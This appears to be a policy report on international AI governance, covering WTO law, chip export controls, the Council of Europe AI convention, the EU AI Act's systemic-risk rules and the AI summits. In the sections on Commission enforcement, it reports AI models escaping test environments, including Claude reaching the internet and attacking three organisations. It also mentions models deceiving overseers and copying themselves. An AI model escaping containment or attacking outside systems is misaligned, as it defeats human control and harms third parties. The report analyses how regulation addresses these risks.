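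That e-commerce agreement now has 67 participating WTO members. Ziegler (2026), in *WTO*, reposts a Swiss government notice opening a public consultation on it, which runs from October 2026 to 28 January 2027. Its legal status in the WTO remains disputed. Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026) reports that four large economies questioned that status in July, while Singapore and China defended the agreement's interim arrangements. Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions* reports that a later meeting reached no decision on WTO reform or the lapsed ban on customs duties for digital transmissions.

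The agreement matters for AI safety mainly because it adds no limits on a member country's freedom to inspect AI code. But regional agreements could add stricter rules. PECC (2025) recommends that CPTPP members take the WTO text as a baseline and expand their own chapter to cover AI governance, among other subjects. Safety rules added there would be in the same chapter as Article 14.17, and negotiators would have to decide which prevails.

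### How a safety test would fare under WTO law

The WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade governs mandatory rules about the characteristics of goods, such as safety standards for toys. It has three main requirements. A rule must not treat imports worse than similar domestic goods or favour one foreign country over another. It must not restrict trade more than necessary to achieve a legitimate aim, such as safety or national security. Governments must base their rules on relevant international standards, unless these would be ineffective or inappropriate.

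A robot with a built-in AI model is a good, so these rules would apply to it. An online chatbot is a service and comes under the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS). Under the GATS, a country must treat all foreign suppliers alike, except where it has listed exemptions. It has to admit foreign suppliers, and treat them as well as domestic ones, only in sectors it has agreed to open.

Suppose a country bars foreign AI services unless the developer has tested the underlying model for its ability to help make biological weapons. Another country, whose company loses business as a result, complains to the WTO.

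A panel would begin with C's promises. Many governments promised to open their markets in "computer services" in the 1990s without chatbots in mind, but such promises can cover new technology. In 2009, the WTO Appellate Body found that China's commitment on distributing sound recordings included music sold over the internet. C's promise on computer services could similarly cover AI.

The panel would then ask what the rule does. In a 2005 case about online gambling, the Appellate Body treated an American ban on remote betting as a quota of zero, which broke a promise to open the market. A test is different, because a supplier that passes can enter. But if C accepted only tests from its own laboratory, and that laboratory took no foreign clients, the rule would have the same effect as a ban. A rule that exempted C's own developers would also discriminate.

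If C had broken a promise, it could still rely on the exception for measures necessary to protect life and health. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, summarise the four things a panel weighs: how important the aim is, how much the measure contributes to it, how much the measure restricts trade, and whether a less restrictive alternative is reasonably available. They think AI's risks would easily make the aim important enough and weigh heavily in favour of strict measures.

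The second may be harder for C. If anyone can download the same model and run it at home, barring the online version does little to keep it from a terrorist. The rule would help more with a powerful model that people can use only through its developer. On the fourth, C could follow the turtle rulings by accepting foreign tests of equal quality, and it could limit the rule to the most capable models.

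C would also have to apply the rule even-handedly. In the gambling case, the United States lost partly because it could not show that its ban applied equally to domestic companies taking remote bets on horse races. C could lose a good safety case in the same way if it gave a local company an extra year to comply.

International standards would make C's position safer if suitable ones existed. For goods, a rule that follows such a standard is presumed not to be an unnecessary obstacle to trade. But governments have not agreed on how to test for dangerous capabilities. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that almost all of the jurisdictions it studied address the same four functions in similar terms but differ on nearly everything else. Of the seventeen that define general-purpose AI, only the European Union and South Korea use both a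 property of the model itself and a numerical threshold.

A weak standard could be worse than none. If governments agreed on an easy test, a country that wanted a harder one might have to explain why the easy test was not enough. Negotiators could reduce this danger by describing the standard as a minimum that countries may exceed.

### The security exception and chip controls

Article XXI of the GATT lets a government take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in certain circumstances, including trade in nuclear materials, arms and military supplies, and war or another "emergency in international relations". The United States has long argued that each government alone decides whether the exception applies.

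A WTO panel rejected that view in April 2019, in the first ruling on the article. Ukraine had complained that Russia was blocking Ukrainian goods on their way to Kazakhstan and other markets. The panel held that it could decide for itself whether an emergency existed. It took an emergency to mean a situation such as armed conflict, heightened tension or general instability. A government may largely define its own security interests, but it must do so in good faith, and its measure must have a plausible connection to them. Russia won because its relations with Ukraine plainly met the test. The panel added that a government must explain itself more fully the further its situation is from armed conflict.

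On 9 December 2022, other panels applied similar reasoning to American tariffs on steel and aluminium and ruled against the United States. The US government rejected the rulings and appealed to the Appellate Body, which cannot hear cases.

Three days after those rulings, China filed a WTO complaint against the American chip controls of that October. GATT generally forbids restricting exports as well as imports, including through licences, and the controls single out China. The complaint has not produced a ruling. China may have seen little point in winning a case that the United States could appeal to an Appellate Body unable to hear it. A strict precedent might also have threatened China's own export controls.

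If a panel did rule, the United States would have a stronger case than it had on steel. Advanced chips have military uses, so the United States could rely on the wording about goods that supply a military establishment, without proving an emergency. But its recent bargaining makes that defence harder, because a panel might doubt that a control protects an essential security interest if the government will lift it for a share of the sales. In *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security*, Calcara and Meyers (2026) report that Donald Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell H200 chips to China in return for a 25 per cent fee. They see three competing motives in American policy: denying technology to rivals, keeping an industrial lead and making deals.

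Exchanging chips for safety commitments raises the same difficulty, though less strongly. The United States could argue that a safety promise, unlike a fee, reduces the danger that justified the export control. Trading a chip licence for soybean purchases would be much harder to defend.

The rest of international law offers little guidance on export controls. In *Export Restrictions in the Field of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum Computing*, Székely (2024) finds it unclear whether export controls amount to economic coercion and whether international law forbids such coercion. He notes that many governments, including the US government, interpreted the prohibition broadly when Arab oil producers imposed an embargo in 1973.

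The security exception is a poor basis for ordinary AI safety rules. A country worried about an accident with a friendly country's chatbot could hardly claim an emergency in relations between the two. The exception for life and health is a better basis, and it also gives the country a reason to apply the rule fairly.

### American pressure on European AI rules

The US government began objecting to foreign AI rules before Trump returned to office. *The Dangers of AI Nationalism and Beggar-Thy-Neighbour Policies* (Aaronson, 2025) cites statements in US trade reports from 2023 and 2024 that AI regulation could distort trade. At the end of 2023, neither Canada nor the EU reported any such barrier.

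The pressure grew in 2025, when the Trump administration openly attempted tactical linkage. In February, Trump signed a memorandum that threatened tariffs over foreign digital taxes and regulations. In August, he threatened tariffs and limits on American chip exports against countries that kept discriminatory digital rules. In November, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick tied relief from steel and aluminium tariffs to changes in the EU's digital rules.

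Most of the public demands concerned digital taxes and two EU laws on online platforms and competition. The main exception was an April 2025 letter in which American diplomats objected to the draft code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI. The joint trade statement of August 2025 committed both sides to address "unjustified digital trade barriers" but did not mention the AI Act, the EU's main AI law.

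In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The EU adopted the delay in July 2026. Most of the duties will now begin in December 2027 instead of August 2026, and those for AI inside regulated products will begin in August 2028 instead of August 2027.

Causes within Europe seem enough to explain this. The bodies writing the technical standards that companies needed to comply had missed their deadlines, and many member states had been slow to appoint regulators. In July 2025, the heads of more than forty European companies asked for a two-year pause. The French and German governments also supported a delay.

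The choice of duties also suggests that Washington did not dictate the change. American AI laboratories had most to fear from the rules on general-purpose models, including those on severe risks, and these took effect on schedule in August 2025. Washington would probably have asked for relief from those rules or from the platform laws.

American pressure may still have contributed. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Brussels had been discussing changes to the AI Act with the Trump administration, and the threat of tariffs strengthened the position of Europeans who already wanted a delay. Pressure could also have effects that don't appear in any legal text, such as making the Commission slower to investigate American companies. Calcara and Meyers expect that commitments made to avoid American tariffs and export controls will keep shaping European AI policy. They also say it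 is unclear whether the EU's commitment to regulating AI helps explain its absence from Pax Silica, an American initiative to keep China from controlling parts of the AI supply chain.

### Export-control clauses in the 2025 trade deals

In several trade deals of 2025, the United States asked partners to support its controls on technology. Under the export-control articles of the agreements they signed that October, Malaysia and Cambodia are to cooperate in controlling sensitive technology and keep their companies from undermining American restrictions. In an August 2025 joint statement with the United States, the EU said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips and planned to adopt security requirements in line with American ones. The United States promised to try to ease chip exports once those requirements were in place.

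These provisions show that the United States can use access to its market and chips to change other countries' technology rules. They address where chips go but do not require anyone to test a model, so a partner could meet all of them while its companies released dangerous models.

The reward is also uncertain, since Malaysia's promise did not exempt it from the chip rule of November 2026. Governments that align their controls and still face new restrictions have less reason to accept a similar deal on safety.

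### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager and colleagues would use the same leverage to enforce safety standards. They propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries, not individual companies or models. To qualify, a country would need laws that meet agreed minimum standards and a regulator able to enforce them. Other countries would then attach two conditions to trade:

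- On imports, they would admit AI products only if every country in the AI supply chain was certified.
- On exports, they would withhold advanced chips and other inputs from countries without a certificate.

The model comes partly from aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration checks whether foreign regulators meet international standards and can bar a country's airlines if its regulator does not. Airlines therefore have a reason to want a competent regulator at home, and AI companies might come to want one too.

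In one version of the standards, developers would need a licence to train a model using more than about 10²⁴ computing operations. Data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips would also need a licence and could not serve unlicensed developers. Because the rules would apply from the start of training, they would also cover models that a company uses only internally.

A stronger version would make enforcement a condition of certification. If a certified country kept buying AI from an uncertified one, it would lose its own certificate and its access to the other members' markets. Members would then enforce the rules by default, and governments would have to organise to avoid doing so. As with the trade bans in the ozone treaty, each new member would make staying out more expensive. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that if one or a few large markets left, others might follow.

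To verify compliance, national regulators would inspect their own companies, and the international body would inspect the regulators. This would keep trade secrets away from foreign inspectors, which might make the plan more acceptable to the United States and China. But outsiders would find it easier to judge a country's laws and staff than the quality of its tests. Smaller countries could ask the international body to monitor their companies directly. The countries with the most advanced companies, whose tests matter most, are the least likely to do so.

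The standards would also need constant revision. If a new method made training ten times more efficient, a developer could build the same model with 10²³ operations and fall below the threshold. The body might not learn of the method, because a government would be reluctant to share it. Trager and colleagues suggest procedures like those nuclear inspectors use for secret intelligence, but expect them to solve only part of the problem.

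Trager and colleagues cite two successes. Civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019 despite an enormous rise in passengers, and the share of countries complying with the international standards on money laundering rose from 36 per cent in 2012 to 76 per cent in 2022. Better aircraft must explain much of the fall in accidents. The rise in compliance shows that the threat of blacklisting can help change laws, but Trager and colleagues note that it is hard to tell whether money laundering has fallen.

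**Discrimination.** They argue that the trade conditions would probably survive a WTO challenge if they reduced risk and followed international standards. They do not fully address the problem with certifying whole countries, which is that a careful developer in an uncertified country would lose its market because of its government's failings, as careful shrimp fishers did in the turtle case. The body could avoid this by letting such a developer qualify through direct monitoring, but that would weaken the pressure on its government. The developer would also still need a regulator willing to act on what the monitors found.

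In a 2012 dispute over dolphin-safe tuna labels, the WTO Appellate Body refused to treat a regional agreement's rules as an international standard, partly because new members could join only by invitation. Standards from an AI certification body that began as a group of American allies could be rejected for the same reason. Opening the body to all WTO members would strengthen its legal position but make strict standards harder to agree on.

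Trager and colleagues recognise that software is harder for governments to control than physical products, so trade rules based on certification could be evaded. A developer in an uncertified country could send its model's weights to a subsidiary in a certified one and sell the service from there. Another company could distil the model into one of its own, leaving little trace of where its abilities came from. A factory could also use an uncertified model to design a car that looked no different from any other at the border.

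Regulators could deal with the first by making large providers declare where each model was trained and by checking data-centre records, but they have no comparable way to police the car. An import condition limited to AI services and to products that contain a model would be far easier to enforce than one covering everything AI helped to make.

The plan also assumed that the leading AI countries would soon have licensing laws to harmonise. The United States still has no such law, and its government has rejected global governance of AI. Without the American market and American chips, the remaining members could still set conditions for selling to their own citizens, but they would have much less to withhold from a country that refused to join.

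## AI safety inside human-rights and mixed-purpose law

The main binding rules on AI so far began with aims other than preventing catastrophe. The Council of Europe's treaty on AI protects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The European Union's AI Act began as a product-safety law that also protected fundamental rights, and negotiators later added rules on the most powerful models.

### A human-rights treaty on AI

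The Council of Europe, which is separate from the EU, has 46 member states, all subject to the European Court of Human Rights. Its Framework Convention on AI opened for signature on 5 September 2024.

Article 16 of the treaty (Council of Europe, 2024) comes closest to AI safety. Each government must have measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. These measures must reflect how severe and how probable the harm is. They must require tests before a system's first use and after major changes, but only "where appropriate". Governments must consider whether to ban or suspend uses that they find incompatible with human rights, though the treaty names none.

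Article 3 limits these duties in four ways:

- **National security.** A government need not apply the convention to AI activities that protect its national security interests, although other international law still applies to them.
- **Defence.** The convention does not cover national defence at all.
- **Research.** It does not cover work on systems that nobody can use yet, unless the testing itself could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.
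- **Private companies.** Governments must apply the convention to public bodies and to companies acting for them. For all other companies, a government can choose between applying the same duties and taking "other appropriate measures".

The Council of Europe's (2024) explanatory report on the treaty accepts voluntary measures as one way to deal with private companies. A government could therefore try to meet a binding duty by encouraging AI developers to make promises. The report also applies the security exemption to security work done by any organisation, so the convention would not cover a model that a private laboratory built for an intelligence agency. The laboratory's commercial models would still be covered.

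### Wider participation for narrower scope

The Council of Europe wanted a treaty that countries around the world could join, so it let eleven non-European observer states take part in the negotiations, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel. Its Parliamentary Assembly, PACE, had always held that the treaty should cover private companies, and an early draft applied to both public and private actors.

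The drafts became more flexible as the talks went on. The Council of Europe's *Convention on AI and human rights (draft July 2023)* (2023) had a separate article on a risk-based approach, but the final treaty has only a clause that lets governments adjust their measures to the severity and probability of harm. In December 2023, after two readings, governments still had reservations on every provision. According to press reports from the following weeks, the United States led a group that wanted the treaty to cover only public bodies unless a country chose otherwise. The choice in Article 3 is a compromise between that position and full coverage of companies.

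Digital Watch's *Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe calls for comprehensive application* reports that PACE regretted the result. According to CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*, PACE attributed the treaty's general and abstract provisions to the need to accommodate different legal and political traditions. PACE also proposed a narrower security exemption.

These concessions have brought in some non-European countries. The Dutch treaty database page *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (Overheid.nl) listed 21 signatories in late October 2026: the EU, fifteen Council of Europe members outside the EU, and five of the eleven observers (Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay). China took no part in the negotiations and has not signed. A Council of Europe leaflet includes all G7 members among the signatories, but France,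 Germany and Italy are included only through the EU.

The treaty enters into force only after five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The EU, which is not a member state, ratified on 15 May 2026, and no other ratification had become public by early December. Even if four more arrived by the end of that month, the treaty could not take effect until April 2027. American ratification looks unlikely, because the United States signed under the Biden administration and the current administration rejects global governance of AI.

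So far, negotiators have narrowed the treaty's scope in return for signatures that bind nobody. A stricter treaty might not have done better, since the EU, which already had its own AI law, took twenty months to ratify this one. But negotiators most wanted the American signature, which now looks the least likely to lead to ratification.

### Whether the convention covers catastrophic risk

Article 16 is worded broadly enough to cover an engineered pandemic, because such a pandemic would violate the right to life on an enormous scale. The explanatory report lists the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, which dealt with the most advanced AI, among the texts that inspired the negotiators. The report also recommends, where appropriate, operational constraints that "cannot be overridden by the system itself", which is close to a safeguard against loss of control.

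But that recommendation appears in a passage on protecting people from automated decisions. The report's examples of risky uses include welfare benefits, credit, hiring, asylum and policing. The convention sets no threshold for powerful models and doesn't list any dangerous capabilities that developers must test for. A government could therefore plausibly claim to comply if it closely supervised hiring software but ignored the risk of AI helping people make bioweapons.

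Article 25 may be more useful. It requires governments to exchange information, as appropriate, about significant risks to human rights. This duty covers risks that arise in research, despite the research exemption. If a model escaped from a laboratory in one member country, the government there would have a legal reason to warn the others.

The consequences of a breach are mild. Each government must set up an independent oversight body and report to a conference of the parties within two years of joining. The conference can make recommendations and help settle disputes, but it cannot impose penalties. The convention also creates no new human rights. Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the convention's principles can still guide the development of existing human-rights standards. On that view, the convention could influence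 courts that can already bind governments.

### Systemic risk in the EU AI Act

The AI Act is much more specific. Under Article 3, a systemic risk must meet three conditions:

1. It is specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models.
2. It has a significant impact on the EU market, either because the model reaches so many users or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
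3. It can spread at scale through the products and services that other companies build on the model.

The harm only has to be foreseeable, so regulators do not have to wait for it to happen. The Act's preamble mentions chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that copy themselves, but also discrimination and disinformation.

The EU AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A common way to estimate this number is to multiply the model's parameters (its adjustable values) by the number of text fragments in the training data, and then by six. By this estimate, training on 15 trillion fragments would take about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations for a model with 400 billion parameters, which is above the threshold, and about 6.3 × 10²⁴ for one with 70 billion, which is below it. The European Commission can also designate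 a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and a developer can argue that a model above it does not.

Developers of models with systemic risk must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Like the convention, the Act exempts military and national-security uses.

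The Act's history offers some support for bundling. The Commission's original 2021 proposal had no rules on general-purpose models. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for the most powerful ones and preferred self-regulation. The European Parliament insisted on binding rules, and the final deal in December contained both the systemic-risk rules and exceptions that governments wanted for police use of facial recognition. The safety rules might have failed as a separate law, although ChatGPT's popularity had also made legislators keener to act.

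### Which risks every developer must assess

The Act leaves the details to a General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted in consultation with companies, governments, researchers and campaigners. The Code is voluntary, but developers that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the law. The drafters had to decide which systemic risks every signatory must assess.

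| Risk | First draft, November 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Always assess | Always assess | Always assess |
| Cyberattacks | Always assess | Always assess | Always assess |
| Loss of control | Always assess | Always assess | Always assess |
| Large-scale manipulation | Always assess | Always assess | Always assess |
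| Large-scale discrimination | Always assess | Optional | Consider for each model, and assess fully if systemic |

The third draft also put other threats to fundamental rights, such as those to privacy and free expression, on the optional list. Companies would have an obvious reason to skip any optional risks that could embarrass them. Rights groups objected that the Act's definition of systemic risk mentions fundamental rights, so a voluntary code had no authority to make them optional. They added that AI systems already discriminate, whereas loss of control was then largely hypothetical. Several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act also protested.

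Defenders of the short list replied that evaluators could test for the risks on it. An evaluator can measure whether a model helps a novice with a step towards a biological weapon, but whether a model discriminates often depends on what a bank or employer uses it for. The definition also covers only risks specific to the most advanced capabilities, and much weaker models can discriminate. The Act's separate rules on high-risk uses, such as hiring, deal with many of these harms.

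The reply is persuasive on discrimination in individual decisions, but the short list is inconsistent with the reply's reasoning. Manipulation of large populations stayed on the list, although it is also hard to test and depends heavily on how people use a model. A single popular model with a consistent bias could also affect millions of people through thousands of products, which is the kind of spread the definition describes.

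The final text of July 2025 lies between the two positions. For each model, a signatory must list possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It then decides which of them are systemic, based on factors such as how fast the harm could spread and whether anyone could reverse it. It must fully assess the systemic risks it identifies, along with the four that apply to every model. A signatory can therefore conclude that discrimination is not a systemic risk for its model, but only after considering it.

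The Code kept weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control as priorities, but not discrimination. Opponents of bundling usually fear the opposite, that rights issues will push catastrophic risk aside. This is one case, and the drafters included prominent researchers who worried about extreme risks, but it shows that a mixed law can put catastrophic risk first if its technical rules set clear priorities.

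The Code specifies which risks to assess, but each company defines the level of risk it considers acceptable and must justify that level to the EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Two developers could therefore run similar bioweapons tests, obtain similar results and reach different decisions about release.

### The Commission's first cases

The duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate models, restrict or withdraw them, and fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

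Its first major test concerns loss of control. In October, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information, following the OpenAI breach of Hugging Face and Anthropic's disclosure that its model Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. *Еврокомиссия расследует «побеги» ИИ-агентов OpenAI и Anthropic из тестовых сред* (2026), from the Russian trade publisher Открытые системы, reports that the AI Office had found the companies' earlier documents insufficient and wanted details of their security procedures, outside evaluations and monitoring of model behaviour.

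In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that these could open that month or slip to January. As of 6 December, the Commission had opened neither, and a spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

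The main legal obstacle is an exemption for research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape a testing environment, and *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute how far the law reaches. The Commission could reply that developers of models with systemic risk must assess risks that stem from "development" as well as from sale and use. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. OpenAI has a second possible defence because its breach happened before the Commission could impose fines.

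If the companies win on the research exemption, the AI Act, Europe's strongest AI law, will not cover a model's escape before release, which is one of the clearest forms of loss of control. The convention is better worded on this point because its research exemption ends when testing could interfere with human rights, and an AI system that breaks into outside computers could easily expose private data. But the EU has declared that it will apply the convention to private companies through the AI Act, so a gap in the Act could become a gap in how the EU carries out the convention.

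### What the right to life can require

Supporters of basing AI safety on human-rights law can point to courts with decades of experience in making governments prevent deaths. In 1993, methane exploded at a rubbish tip in Istanbul and killed 39 people living nearby. Experts had warned officials of the danger two years earlier. In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), the European Court of Human Rights held that Turkey had violated the right to life. It said governments must regulate dangerous activities through licensing, safety rules and supervision, and must inform the public about the risks.

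The same reasoning could apply to AI. If a government's own testers warned that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and officials did nothing, relatives of the victims could argue that the state had failed in its duty. The United Nations committee that monitors the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights goes further, writing in *General Comment No. 36* (2018) that a state can violate the right to life by failing to address a foreseeable threat even if nobody dies.

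Courts have also begun to accept cases about widespread risks. In January 2025, the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Italy over decades of illegal toxic waste dumping near Naples. Residents did not have to prove that the pollution had caused a particular illness, and the Court gave Italy two years to adopt a plan. A similar ruling on AI could force a government to regulate when its legislature would not.

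Linking AI safety to rights law also brings it allies. In November 2026, the European Parliament voted 405 to 133 for a resolution that dealt mainly with AI in democratic institutions and fundamental rights. According to The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance* (2026), the resolution also called for an international agreement on technologies that affect global security. Legislators who care mostly about privacy or elections supported a demand that specialists in catastrophic risk also make. However, the resolution is not binding, and legislators give up little by supporting it.

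The remedies in the two instruments are less helpful for preventing disasters. Under the convention, people whose rights an AI system has affected must be able to complain to an authority, but someone who merely fears that a laboratory is careless might not qualify. Under the AI Act, any person can complain to a national authority about a suspected breach, but companies that build products on a general-purpose model are the ones with a specific right to complain about it to the AI Office. A panel of independent scientists can also alert the Office to a systemic risk. The Act therefore depends more on experts than on victims for catastrophic risk, which makes sense because a remedy after a catastrophe would come too late.

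### Identifiable victims and unwilling states

Courts decide the cases people bring, which favours harms with identifiable victims. Suppose a biased benefits system wrongly cuts off 1,000 families every year, while a poorly guarded AI model has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing a million deaths. The model would cause an average of 1,000 deaths a year, a far greater harm. But the families can bring documents and witnesses to court this year, whereas the model will probably have no victims for centuries.

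In its 2024 climate ruling against Switzerland, the European Court of Human Rights rejected the claims of four elderly women because climate change had not affected them severely enough as individuals. It accepted a claim from their association, however, and found that Switzerland had done too little to cut emissions. An association of people exposed to AI risk could try the same route, even if its members could not meet the test for individual claims. Its evidence would be weaker, because climate scientists largely agree about the effects of warming, while AI experts disagree widely about the probability of a catastrophe.

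Human-rights enforcement also has limited geographic reach. The European Court can rule against Switzerland or Italy, but no comparable court can order the United States or China to regulate its AI laboratories. China has not ratified the Covenant, and the United States does not accept individual complaints under it.

Bundling safety with rights can also keep governments out of negotiations. The Council of Europe opened its talks to non-European countries "sharing the values and aims" of the organisation, a description that does not fit China. A Chinese government willing to keep bioweapons from terrorists would still have reason to refuse a treaty against arbitrary surveillance and censorship. An agreement limited to catastrophic risk would remove this obstacle.

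This objection is much stronger against a treaty than against a domestic law. The AI Act applies to Chinese companies that offer their models in the EU, and it did not need China's consent. The objection also cannot fully explain why some countries have not joined the convention. Argentina, Australia and Mexico took part in the convention's negotiations but had not signed it by late October 2026.

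### Three blocs and three conditions

In the 2026 essay *A Commentary on Why Global AI Governance is Failing Human Rights*, Harvard philosopher Risse offers a broader explanation of why rights-based rules for AI are weak. Risse argues that such rules need a regulator with three things at once. The first is governance reach, meaning the practical ability to make and enforce rules for the main developers. The second is technological power, meaning advanced AI companies, computing capacity and data within its jurisdiction. The third is a commitment to human rights that limits both the state and the market.

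| | Governance reach | Technological power | Commitment to rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Strong | Strong | Missing |
| United States | Weak | Strongest | Seriously deficient |
| European Union | Partial outside Europe | Weak | Strongest, with gaps |

Risse calls this a trilemma, although he accepts that one jurisdiction could in principle have all three. He argues that none of the three blocs does, that each would be hard to reform, and that other countries lose something whichever bloc they follow. He sees a "Brussels paradox" in which the EU has the most thoughtful rules but the least power over the technology. Foreign companies often follow EU rules to keep European customers, but he expects this to work less well for training, which outsiders can hardly see.

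The investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic will test that expectation, since they concern events inside two American laboratories. The Commission learned of the breaches after the companies disclosed them, which fits Risse's argument. But if the Commission can make both companies change how they contain their models, Risse will have underestimated Europe's reach.

Risse's description of the United States already needs some revision. In June 2026, the Commerce Department had Anthropic's models withdrawn within hours, so Washington can govern its developers when it wants to. But the order had nothing to do with human rights, and officials published no general standard. Risse also overstates when he writes that all three blocs have ratified the relevant human-rights law, because China has not ratified the Covenant.

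For catastrophic risk, the third condition could require only that a government care about preventing mass deaths, not that it protect free speech. China might meet that lower standard while failing Risse's, which is the central argument for keeping safety negotiations separate. The counterargument is that a government unchecked by courts or critics can more easily hide a failed safety test. Free expression and whistleblower protections therefore matter even to someone who cares only about preventing catastrophe.

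Some of Risse's proposals do not depend on shared values. He still considers a worldwide moratorium on advanced AI sensible, but concedes that calling for one without a plan is only a wish. In the meantime, he recommends compulsory reporting of serious AI failures, modelled on aviation, and a fund to help poorer countries govern AI. China could accept both without changing how it treats its citizens, and the incident channel it agreed with the United States in September is a small step towards compulsory reporting. Risse would also ban the export of AI for mass surveillance. Beijing would probably refuse the ban, and if negotiators put it in the same treaty as incident reporting, they could lose both measures.

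## Whether wider agendas crowd out catastrophic risk

Governments that combine AI safety with other subjects may end up neglecting it, even when nobody objects to the safety terms. Critics of the international AI summits think this has happened since 2023, as hosts added jobs, energy and economic growth to an agenda that began with the dangers of the most advanced models. The evidence comes from the summit declarations, a new scientific panel at the United Nations, and experiments on how people react to news about AI.

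### Four summit declarations

Britain held the first summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and South Korea, France and India hosted the next three. The table's entry for Seoul is based on the ministers' statement, which had more signatories and more detail on severe risks than the leaders' declaration.

| Summit | Endorsed by | Language on severe harm | Main safety commitment | Other aims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
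| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | "Catastrophic" harm; "issues of control" | Support a research network on the safety of advanced models | Human rights, development, public services |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Help with chemical or biological weapons; evasion of human oversight | Work on thresholds for severe risk, with proposals before the Paris summit | Innovation and inclusivity |
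| Paris, February 2025 | About 57 states and several international bodies | None | None on severe risk | Access to AI, jobs, energy, market concentration |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 89 countries, the EU and a UN agency | None | A voluntary collection of tools and best practices | Growth, skills, science, access to computing |

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023) already had a broad agenda, covering housing, education, bias, privacy and the digital divide as well as advanced AI. Participating governments still warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models. They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, but set no limits on developers.

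At Seoul, governments widened the agenda while becoming more precise about safety. The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) has a separate heading for each of the three aims in its title. Under safety, ministers recognised that a model could pose severe risks by helping non-state actors make chemical or biological weapons, deceiving its overseers, or copying itself without permission. They planned to identify the thresholds at which such risks become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready for the next summit. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) adds that developers including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and the Chinese company Zhipu AI promised to adopt frameworks to keep their models' risks tolerable.

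Governments dropped the thresholds at the Paris summit. Transformer's *Leaked* reproduces a draft from 30 January 2025, eleven days before the summit opened, and the thresholds are already missing from it. The only risks named in the draft are those "to information integrity", and the signed version kept that passage. Safety appears in a list of questions for "a global reflection", alongside gender equality, linguistic diversity and intellectual property. The summit's concrete results included a platform for public-interest AI and plans to study how AI affects energy and jobs.

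The declaration of the 2026 AI Impact Summit in New Delhi went further in the same direction. *AI summitry growth beats safety*, from the think tank Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), points out that the declaration does not contain the words "risk" or "safety". The closest passage says that understanding "the potential security aspects remains important", then recognises the importance of voluntary industry measures. The word "voluntary" appears ten times.

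The word "risk", including "risks" and "risk-based", appears 18 times in the Bletchley declaration, 22 times in the Seoul ministers' statement, once in the Paris draft and never in the New Delhi text. Such counts can mislead, since "catastrophic" appears once in the Bletchley text and never in the Seoul statement, even though the ministers at Seoul described the dangers in more detail.

A subject can also fade from official documents because governments have acted on it. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026) studied AI governance documents with software that groups passages by topic. It found that EU documents moved from ethical principles towards enforcement and technical compliance between 2018 and 2025, as the EU turned its principles into law. The summit countries, by contrast, did not replace their plan for the Seoul thresholds with a joint rule.

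### Why the safety language disappeared

The simplest explanation is that the new subjects displaced catastrophic risk. Transformer's *India's AI summit is trying to do too much* predicted that the New Delhi summit's lack of focus would make concrete results unlikely. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, contrasts the first summit's clear ambitions on advanced AI with work in other forums such as the United Nations and the G20. On this view, the summits gave up a specialised role to do work that other bodies were already doing.

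The agenda widened at the Seoul summit while the safety language became more precise, which is hard to reconcile with crowding out. A declaration has no fixed length, so adding a paragraph on energy does not require cutting one on bioweapons. A wider agenda could still leave ministers and their staff less time for catastrophic risk, but the published texts would not show this.

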